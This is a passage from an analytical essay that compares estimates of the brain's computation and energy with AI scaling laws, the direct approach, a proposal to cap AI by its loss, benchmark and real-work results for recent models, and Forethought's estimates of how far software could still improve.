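Ma and Guo (2026) give the highest of the recent estimates in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*. They model groups of neurons as spheres and put the brain's maximum at 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by one method and 6.24 × 10¹⁸ by another. A preprint, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), has the same two figures and calculates the lower figure by multiplying 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, the fastest that a neuron can fire before it has to recover.

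A brain can't run at that rate. Sandberg cites a calculation that an average of more than 3.1 spikes per second would use more energy than the brain normally consumes. With Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same multiplication gives about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The new estimate is high because it assumes that every neuron fires at top speed, so it provides little reason to raise Carlsmith's range. The higher figure, 6.24 × 10¹⁸, instead assumes that the brain stores 7.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes and can work through them in 50 milliseconds.

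Ma and Guo also conclude that the brain is 79% as efficient as Landauer's limit allows. They calculate that it must dissipate at least 2.37 watts, compared with the roughly 3 watts it actually spends on computing and communication. At body temperature, 2.37 watts is enough for 8 × 10²⁰ erasures per second, or 128 for each of their FLOP. Sandberg made a similar calculation from a study of simple model neurons, in which each spike loses about one bit of information. At that rate the brain loses 10¹¹ bits per second, for which Landauer's limit requires only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, so the brain uses tens of billions of times more energy than it has to. (Sandberg prints the limit at body temperature as 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, less than half the correct value of 3.0 × 10⁻²¹, but the error hardly matters here.) Both calculations use Landauer's limit, but their figures for how many bits a brain erases per second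 differ by a factor of billions.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measure the brain by what comes out of it. A fast typist writes 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

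They find similar rates in activities very unlike typing. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, taking in about 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 bits per second. The highest rates in their survey, for reading and for recognising objects, are 45 to 50 bits per second.

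The senses take in far more than the ten bits per second that the brain produces. The six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so the brain seems to discard all but about one bit in 100 million. Zheng and Meister consider this unexplained, and ask why the brain needs billions of neurons for such a low output.

Zheng and Meister use the same approach to estimate how much a brain stores. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses can hold about five bits, the brain has room for about 50 terabytes. But a person who took in information at close to the maximum rate for a hundred years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, and the genome could supply at most another 0.8 gigabytes. They conclude that a brain never needs to hold more than about 5 gigabytes, over a billion times less than the capacity that Ma and Guo assume. Byrnes had independently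 guessed 10 gigabytes or less. He later raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books.

Critics mostly accept the measurements but question what they leave out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of turning one face of a Rubik's cube. Zheng and Meister count the choice of which face to turn but not the finger positioning, grip or corrections by touch, because these don't change which move the person makes. The count similarly misses part of a conversation, since a few words can convey a lot to someone who already shares the speaker's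 language and history. Jiang adds that all the measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies, so they leave open whether thoughts run faster inside the head.

Even if ten bits per second is right, it can't be converted into FLOP/s, because the rate of output doesn't determine how much computation produced it. A chess player who chooses among 32 possible moves produces five bits, and so does a program that examines a billion positions before making the same choice. The low rate does make it easier to take seriously Sandberg's suggestion that a machine might need to process only the brain's higher-level representations, such as goals and concepts, and not the billions of neural firings beneath them. In that case, every estimate based on neurons would be far too high. This remains only a possibility, because nobody knows how to build such a machine with all of a person's abilities.

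### Krauss's ten terawatts

Some writers have used the brain to argue that AI will need too much energy. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the physicist Lawrence Krauss estimated that, with the computers of the time, a machine with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of what humanity consumed. The brain uses about 10 watts, a trillion times less. If the efficiency of computers doubled every three years, matching the brain would take about 40 doublings, or 120 years.

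Krauss's argument combines the efficiency of existing computers, a trend and an unstated estimate of how much the brain computes, but no physical limit. Sandberg tried to recover the estimate. He estimated that the average computer uses 25 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per operation, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. For efficient GPUs, which use about one nanojoule or less per operation, he got around 10²².

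The higher figure is probably closer to what Krauss's argument implies. Sandberg based the 25 nanojoules on computers using 2.5 terawatts, but *Energetics of the brain and AI*, a companion to his original blog post, says they used about one petawatt-hour a year, out of world electricity production of 22. Since 22 petawatt-hours a year is 2.5 terawatts, he seems to have attributed all the world's electricity use to computers. If they used one petawatt-hour, an operation took about 1.1 nanojoules on average, and the brain in Krauss's argument performs about 9 × 10²¹ operations per second.

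The figure of 9 × 10²¹ operations per second is higher than nearly all published estimates. Sandberg knew of only one in the same range, by the philosopher Paul Thagard, who suggested that individual protein molecules might act as computing elements. The figure is also doubtful on physical grounds, because a brain working at that rate on 10 watts would spend about 10⁻²¹ joules on each operation, a third of Landauer's limit at body temperature. Unless most of the brain's operations erase no information, the figure is too high.

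Sandberg mainly objects that assuming a number of operations and then working out the energy "will give you any answer you want". The table repeats Krauss's calculation with other numbers, at one nanojoule per FLOP.

| Computation per brain (FLOP/s) | Power needed in 2015 | Doublings to reach 10 watts | Years, at three per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 kilowatts | 10 | 30 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 megawatt | 17 | 50 |
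| 10¹⁷ | 100 megawatts | 23 | 70 |
| 10²¹ | 1 terawatt | 37 | 110 |
| 10²² (roughly Krauss's) | 10 terawatts | 40 | 120 |

Chips have also improved faster than Krauss expected. At today's 10¹³ FLOP per joule, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes about 100 watts, and 10²² FLOP/s takes one gigawatt, the output of a large power station. Part of the gain comes from less precise arithmetic, and these figures leave out cooling. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, computers have come within a factor of ten of the brain's power use in eleven years. They don't need to match it, since a machine that used a megawatt to do a person's work would still show that AI can do that work.

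Sandberg also rejects the assumption that a person and a machine need similar amounts of energy for the same task, and regards the brain's energy use as "merely a proof of existence". A computer sorts a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour.

### An equation for the energy use of a superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach an even more discouraging figure than Krauss did. They argue that a superintelligence is highly unlikely on present types of computer, because it would need more energy than civilisation has. Their equation is

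E = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power of a human brain, 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same computation, which the paper sets at 2.7 × 10¹³. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, 8 billion. The factor s is the margin by which it has to surpass them, which the paper sets at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The product of all four is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the output of the Sun. For a machine that only has to surpass one person, the paper leaves out G and gets 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

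The estimate depends almost entirely on f, which comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. Its supercomputer used 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons of mouse cortex. Stiefel and Coggan multiply this power by 10 for a whole mouse brain and by another 1,000 for a human one, which gives 2.7 gigawatts. They then say that the brain is 9 × 10⁸ times more efficient. Because the simulation took more than eight hours to cover one second of the mouse's life, they multiply that ratio by 30,000 and arrive at 2.7 × 10¹³.

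Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2.3 × 10⁸, not 9 × 10⁸, so f should be about 7 × 10¹² and both totals are four times too high. The error changes little in an estimate this large.

A more serious problem is that f includes an estimate of how much computation is required. For a human brain, the simulation would need a computer of 14.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and would still run 30,000 times slower than the brain itself. Matching the brain's speed would therefore take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s, if the machine worked at its full rate throughout. This is over 400 million times Carlsmith's central figure, and about 400 times the amount he thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed. Most of f reflects Stiefel and Coggan's choice to simulate the brain in such detail, although they present it as a measure of how inefficient computers are.

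The table shows how the totals change with more efficient chips and lower estimates of the brain's computation. Rows from the third onward use today's efficiency of 10¹³ FLOP per joule, compared with about 5 × 10⁹ for the Blue Brain computer.

| Assumptions | Power to surpass one person (watts) | Power to surpass everyone (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Division corrected | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
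| Same simulation, today's chips | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 10²¹ |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s per brain | 3 × 10⁸ | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per brain | 30,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain | 300 | 2.4 × 10¹² |

Better chips reduce the corrected totals by a factor of about 2,000, and Carlsmith's central estimate reduces them by a further factor of 400 million. The machine that surpasses one person then needs 300 watts, less than a microwave oven. The machine that surpasses everyone needs about twice the generating capacity of the United States, which is still physically possible.

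Stiefel and Coggan agree that an AI need not copy the brain's biology, but maintain that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out" either way. They compare this to pulling a cart a given distance, which takes the same work whether a car or an ox does it. They also think the simulation understates the brain's computation, because it leaves out many of the processes by which cells handle information. In their view, much simpler model neurons would "certainly not suffice", and clever algorithms are too inflexible to count as intelligent. They allow that a model without precise biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, but say this would not solve the problem.

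For a machine that only has to surpass one person, the paper's own figure of 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts divided by 1,000 is slightly less than the generating capacity of the United States. With the division corrected, the result is about a fifth of that capacity. This contradicts the paper's claim that any reasonable assumptions lead to a figure orders of magnitude above what a large industrial country produces.

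The comparison with the cart also fails. Physics defines the work of moving a cart without reference to the ox, but there is no such definition of the computation in a thought. Stiefel and Coggan obtained their figure for that computation by simulating the brain's cells. The equivalent for the cart would be to simulate the ox's muscles cell by cell and treat the energy the computer used as the energy needed to move the cart.

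Byrnes gives an example where we know both how much computation a task takes and how much it takes to simulate the hardware that does it. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to imitate it perfectly on a PC struggled to reach full speed with a 3-gigahertz processor, which is a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s people played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, using programs that imitated the console less exactly. Another program simulates old arcade games transistor by transistor, and in 2011 even the fastest computers could not use this method to run *Pong*, a game from 1972, at full speed. Someone who estimated the computation needed for *Pong* from that simulation would have concluded that no computer of 2011 could play it.

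These examples don't prove that intelligence has a similar shortcut. Stiefel and Coggan could be right that a machine with all of a person's abilities has to be about as complex as a brain. But they assume this without showing it, and without that assumption their equation gives only the energy needed to imitate a brain in one very detailed way.

The factor G has a similar weakness. They justify it by pointing out that groups solve problems better than individuals, but concede that ten people don't think ten times as much as one. Their comparison with apes suggests that intelligence doesn't simply add up across brains. A thousand chimpanzees have far more brain tissue than a dozen engineers, but only the engineers can build a radio.

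## Estimates taken from current AI models

Developers know how much arithmetic their AI models do, so estimates based on these models don't require guessing how many operations a neuron is equivalent to. Developers can also train a series of models of different sizes and compare the results. Estimating capability from computation this way takes two steps. The first is to estimate loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from the amount of computation, using a formula that fits well over a wide range. The second is to estimate what the model can do from its loss, and nobody has a formula for that.

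### How loss falls with computation

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its error on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its loss is the average error over a long test text. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 is therefore a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip.

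The usual formula comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to the limited text. E is the loss that would remain if N and D were both infinite. The DeepMind team's values were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

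They fitted the formula to more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the fit covers at most the range from 2 × 10¹⁸ to 5 × 10²² FLOP. The team then trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Returns on computation diminish steeply. If a developer divides computation between model size and training text in the best proportion, halving the gap between L and E takes about 90 times as much computation, and cutting it to a tenth takes about three million times as much.

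Researchers call such formulas scaling laws, but this one is a curve fitted to one type of model and one collection of text. It doesn't follow from any law of physics, and other models or text would give different constants.

### The direct approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to relate a model's loss to human-level work without using the brain as a reference. They were dissatisfied with a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which combined six comparisons with biology and gave a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude for the computation needed for training. Their alternative became known as the direct approach.

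They base their estimate on the assumption that "indistinguishability implies competence" rather than on the brain. They argue that if an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of real scientists, the model must be at least as competent as the scientists. But a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from people, since a program can play excellent Go in a style no person would use. The method therefore estimates an amount of training computation that would be enough, and a model that doesn't imitate people might need much less.

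The calculation starts from the gap L − E. Barnett and Besiroglu take E to be the unpredictability of human text itself, so the gap measures how far the model's text departs from human text, per token. An ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely each token is under both hypotheses, gains that much evidence from every token on average. Starting from even odds, the judge reaches 90% confidence after about

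k = 1.76 / (L − E)

tokens. For Chinchilla, the gap is about 0.25 and the judge needs only seven tokens.

Human judges are slower, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply k by a slowdown factor. The middle of their range for this factor is about 53, which would let Chinchilla pass as human for about 380 tokens, or a few paragraphs. They then choose the length of text the model has to sustain, work out the gap this requires, and use the scaling law to find the computation needed. The table shows the results for several lengths.

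| Length of text (tokens) | Judge 10 times slower than ideal | 53 times slower | 290 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 (a typical scientific paper) | 10³⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 21,000 (middle of their range) | 6 × 10³⁹ | 10³⁵ | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| 140,000 (roughly a book) | 10⁴⁵ | 3 × 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10³⁵ |

The middle case needs 10³⁵ FLOP, about ten billion times the largest training run of 2023. Barnett and Besiroglu call their estimate highly speculative. The corners of their table require extreme values of both inputs, but they are more than 18 orders of magnitude apart, which is not much narrower than the spread Barnett and Besiroglu objected to in Cotra's forecast.

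Both inputs are guesses. Epoch AI, the research group where Barnett and Besiroglu worked, took the ranges for its interactive version of the model from an internal poll. It described the slowdown factor as perhaps the most subjective number in the model. The interactive version also lists A as 306, apparently a slip for 406, which would change the results by a factor of about two. Experimenters could measure the slowdown by asking people to pick out model-written text and comparing their performance with that of an ideal judge.

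Epoch AI also lowered the estimates, because they were meant as an upper bound and it thought the true requirement was probably within a few orders of magnitude of them. Its adjustment lowers 10³⁵ FLOP to about 10³². Under the default settings, the adjusted estimates and projections of spending, chips and software gave a median date of 2029 for AI that transforms the economy as much as the industrial revolution did.

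Even with better inputs, the method would extrapolate the scaling law far beyond the data used to fit it. The fit covered only about four orders of magnitude, and the middle case lies more than twelve orders of magnitude beyond its largest run. That case would also require roughly 5 × 10¹⁸ tokens of training text, or several thousand books for every person alive.

It also requires a gap of only 0.0044, so the exact value of E matters. E is the loss at which this type of model seems to level off, and the method assumes that this equals the unpredictability of human text. If the text is slightly more predictable, so that a perfect predictor would reach 1.68 rather than 1.69, models of this type could never get close enough, however much computation they used.

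The assumption about competence also has a problem, because readers can't check an experimental result from the text of a paper. A model that invented plausible results with the right frequency could write papers indistinguishable from real ones without having learned anything about the world. Indistinguishable text is better evidence of competence when readers can check the text itself, as they can with a proof or a working program.

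The direct approach's middle estimate is 10³⁵ FLOP, which would take 10²² joules at today's 10¹³ FLOP per joule. That is less than 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a year. At the highest estimate, 10⁴⁵ FLOP, even chips at Forethought's version of Landauer's limit would need more than twenty years of all that sunlight. The middle estimate therefore fits within physical limits, but the uncertainty is too large to rely on that result. The highest estimate doesn't show that human-level AI is impossible either, because it is an estimate of how much computation would be enough, which may be more than is necessary.

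### A proposal to limit AI by its loss

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He argues that most AI techniques merely harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large amount of text. Under his proposal, companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

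OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea eight days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" but didn't suggest where the first limit should be.

Choosing a limit requires knowing which abilities appear at which loss. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. These numbers aren't comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94, since OpenAI measures loss on its own code. The first three figures are for models whose abilities people had already seen, but the last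 is a forecast, and OpenAI has no established law from which to derive it. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the scale.

The difficulty arises partly because loss is an average. Suppose one model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, while another gives 90% to nine correct tokens out of ten and 0.25% to the tenth. Both have a loss of 0.69. If the tenth token is usually the one that determines the result of a calculation, the second model will write fluently but get the answer wrong.

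Loss also depends on how a program divides text into tokens. If a model has a total error of 900 on a text of 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.9. Another program might divide the same text into 800 longer tokens, and a model that predicted the text equally well would have a loss of about 1.1. OpenAI's GPT-4o divides text differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. He still considers perplexity highly useful, mainly for tracking one company's models over time.

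Jared Kaplan, one of the physicists Carlsmith consulted about Landauer's limit and the brain, is now chief science officer at Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) reports Anthropic's loss figures and explains why loss would be a poor basis for a limit. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, and the loss figures don't reflect this stage at all.

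oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives some of Kaplan's evidence. The third column of the table is an index of capability, on which higher is better.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, scores 12 points below o3 despite having a lower loss. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

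Lower loss still seems to improve capability among models trained in similar ways. In these figures, GPT-4.5 scores ten points above GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model. Pachocki never claimed that perplexity should be the only measure. The two sides disagree mainly about what would happen if a limit depended on perplexity. Kaplan expects that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous, and points out that they could also change the measured perplexity by altering the training or the test format.

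Most arguments from physical limits are about how much computation there can be. A cap on computation, combined with a scaling law, would at most imply that loss can't fall below some value. But models with the same loss already differ widely in ability, so capability could keep rising after loss stopped falling.

### A tie on the index and a gap at work

One could skip loss and relate computation directly to scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many of these scores into a single number, which can hide differences between skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

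Benchmarks also tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find relevant background themselves and use several tools, and the graders applied the same standards they would to a colleague's work. The leading models in October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, averaged 65%.

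Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the successors of those two. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are nearly tied at the top of the index, but on Epoch AI's own work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

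The tasks come from one small organisation, so the 17-point gap might be smaller or larger in another workplace. But if two models can tie on an index and differ this much at work, even a formula that predicted the index perfectly from computation would leave much unknown about what the models could do in a job.

The failures also do not show how much computation the work needs. A better-trained model might succeed with the same amount, just as o1 did better than GPT-4o with the same loss.

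### Three dollars per calculation

Current models provide stronger evidence about what they can do, because each success is an existence proof that requires no scaling law or count of operations.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested agents on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. The problems were unpublished, so the models couldn't have memorised the solutions. Each problem would typically take a world expert about a day or less, and the agents had the tools a physicist would have. The benchmark included problems that were easy for agents, which benchmark designers often discard. GPT-6 Astra gave the correct final answer to 49 of the 50, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Graders had first marked several of these answers wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

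The price gives a rough upper bound on the energy. Suppose that the entire $3 went on electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. It would buy 30 kilowatt-hours, or

30 × 3.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10⁸ joules

An expert's brain, at 20 watts, uses about 6 × 10⁵ joules in an eight-hour day. The machine therefore used at most about 190 times as much energy as the brain, or 37 times as much as the expert's whole body at 100 watts. For a problem that takes the expert only an hour, the machine would use at most about 1,500 times as much energy as the brain.

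The true figure is probably well below 10⁸ joules, since the $3 also has to pay for chips and buildings. In 2023, an H100 chip cost ten times as much as its electricity. If GPT-6 Astra's costs divide the same way, a problem took about 10⁷ joules, or 17 times what the brain uses in the eight hours.

The bound can also be used to check estimates from the brain. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, 10⁸ joules is enough for about 10²¹ FLOP. Spread over eight hours, this is 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, within the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ that Carlsmith considered plausible for matching the brain. Stiefel and Coggan's figure of 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, for a machine that surpasses one person, is far above the bound. Such a machine would use about $780 billion worth of electricity in an eight-hour day. However, Stiefel and Coggan were describing a machine with all of a person's abilities, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't have all of them.

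At 10⁸ joules per problem, a year's sunlight on Earth would be enough for about 10¹⁶ problems, or more than a million for every person alive. This conclusion doesn't require an estimate of how much the brain computes, but it does depend on an observation about one machine, because physics gives only the amount of energy available.

### What the price leaves out

A price gives an upper bound on energy use only if it covers the cost of the energy, and AI companies may sell below cost to attract customers. If OpenAI charged only a tenth of what the electricity cost, the bound would rise to 10⁹ joules. Cheaper electricity would also raise the bound, since $3 would buy more than three times as much at $0.03 per kilowatt-hour. The conclusion about sunlight would survive such errors, because even if the bound were a thousand times too low, there would still be enough energy for over a thousand problems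 per person each year.

The $3 may also include little of the energy used to train the model. A data centre that drew 100 megawatts for four months would use about 10¹⁵ joules. If the resulting model solved only ten million problems, training would add 10⁸ joules to each and double the bound. Over ten billion problems, it would add only 10⁵ joules to each. Copies of a program can share one round of training in this way, while each new human expert has to learn physics again.

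The figure for the expert also leaves out training. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ joules in the 30 years before its owner becomes an expert. Spread over a career of 10,000 working days, this adds about 2 × 10⁶ joules to each day, more than three times what the brain uses during the day's work.

The most important limitation is that each problem in *TheoPhysEval* had a definite final answer, and somebody had already decided that the question was worth asking and stated it precisely. Grading was automatic and based only on the final answer. A model could not get 49 right by luck, but it could reach a correct answer through a derivation with a gap that a physicist would have to fill before publishing.

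Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, graded physics problems part by part. On 63 problems that required deriving a published result, the best of their five models fully solved 43 and the worst 31. Another 43 problems changed the conditions of a known theory and asked what would follow. Without tools, the models fully solved between 8 and 32 of these. Four of the five did better with tools but still made conceptual errors and left out steps. Chandra and colleagues used different models and problems, so these results don't contradict theirs, but they do suggest that $3 per correct answer isn't yet the price of a complete piece of theoretical physics.

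## Estimates taken from past progress

A physical limit sets the point where progress must stop, but estimating how far away that point is, or when anyone will reach it, also requires knowing where technology stands now and how fast it is improving. Both come from the record of past engineering. Krauss, for instance, needed a trend in chip efficiency to get from ten terawatts to 120 years. Two more recent arguments rely on past progress less openly, because they phrase their conclusions in terms of physics. Forethought estimates that software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude before it reaches "effective physical limits". Dettmers argues that physical constraints leave AI only a year or two of further scaling.

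### Where the twelve orders of magnitude come from

Forethought estimates that a person uses 10²⁴ FLOP to learn over a lifetime, which is what a brain working at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do in about 30 years. It assumes that GPT-6, which did not exist in March 2025, would be as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-2, and that training it would therefore take 10²⁹ FLOP. If each computation by GPT-6 were as useful as one by a brain, the model would have needed 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does, so software would have to improve by 5 orders of magnitude just to catch up.

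Forethought then considers improvements beyond the brain. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and their study material could be much better. Evolution found the brain's algorithms by blind search, within the constraints of biology. Forethought uses Davidson and Houlden's estimate that such factors leave room for another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, which brings the total to 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

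The 10²⁴ figure is an estimate of what brains do, the 10²⁹ figure extends a trend across two generations of language models, and the range of 4 to 10 is a judgement. None of these is a physical limit, which would require a proof that learning takes a minimum amount of computation. Forethought doesn't offer such a proof. Physics alone doesn't show whether the room for better software is 3 orders of magnitude or 30.

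The first step also depends on which brain estimate one uses. Carlsmith's plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s extends a hundredfold below and above the figure that Forethought's calculation implies. The table repeats the calculation at both ends of that range and at 10²¹ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed. The last two columns are in orders of magnitude.

| Computation per brain (FLOP/s) | Lifetime of learning (FLOP) | Gap to 10²⁹ FLOP | Total room for better software |
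|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 7 | 11 to 17 |
| 10¹⁵ (original figure) | 10²⁴ | 5 | 9 to 15 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 3 | 7 to 13 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | −1 | 3 to 9 |

A high estimate for the brain makes human-level AI seem to need more compute, but it also makes existing software seem more efficient by comparison. In the last row, the hypothetical GPT-6 already learns ten times as efficiently as a person, so all the remaining room for improvement depends on the judgement about how far AI can improve on brains.

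The choice of model also matters. Researchers usually put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would make the gap only 1.3 orders of magnitude. But the method needs a model about as capable as a person, and GPT-4 was much less capable than a human expert. Forethought acknowledges that even GPT-6 might be more or less useful per computation than a brain.

The estimate of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude is harder to check. Suppose a chemist has spent a tenth of her waking life in focused study. Training a machine on only the equivalent of that tenth would save one order of magnitude if she used nothing she learned in the rest of her waking life. But she probably does use some of it, such as what she learned about liquids by playing in the bath.

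Forethought also uses the 12 as its estimate of how far an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds better AI, could go if AI improved only software. If AI also improved chip technology, the total would be 18.

Forethought's higher totals of 23 and 32 also count more chips and the energy to run them. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and supposes that this share could grow a hundredfold. It also estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude. The amount of sunlight limits the solar factor, but the hundredfold factor is a guess about society, because it depends on what people want to use electricity for.

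Forethought says it is less confident in the methods and conclusions of this note. It warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit does. It also thinks the software total could be too low, because software can improve in ways other than learning more efficiently.

Others see far less room. Cannell considers the brain's algorithms efficient already, and Dettmers calls the transformer, the design behind most language models, "close to physically optimal". Part of the disagreement is about what counts as software. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of model recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs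 and training methods had made it 3.7 times more efficient. Even if nobody could improve on the transformer, better data, the larger source of progress, would remain.

### Five years or fifty

Converting the 12 orders of magnitude into a date also requires a rate of progress, and published rates differ widely. According to Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Epoch AI found that the computation needed to reach a given loss falls about threefold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls 16- to 60-fold each year, based on the models that reached that level with less computation than any before them.

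These methods measure different things. MIRI's "catch-up" rate applies to repeating what someone has already achieved, which a developer can do by copying methods or training on a stronger model's output. It is also based on capability scores, which improve for reasons that don't show up in loss. Patel and Han's two factors multiply to about 44 over six years, or a factor of 1.9 per year, the lowest of these rates.

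The table shows how many years software would take to use up the room that Forethought estimates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 9 orders of magnitude | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 33 | 44 | 55 |
| 3-fold (Epoch AI) | 19 | 25 | 31 |
| 16-fold (MIRI, low) | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| 60-fold (MIRI, high) | 5 | 7 | 8 |

The uncertainty in the rate matters more here than the uncertainty in the distance. There is also little reason to expect any of these rates to hold for so long. Patel and Han measured an improvement of 1.6 orders of magnitude over six years, so a forecast of 12 orders of magnitude extends it more than sevenfold.

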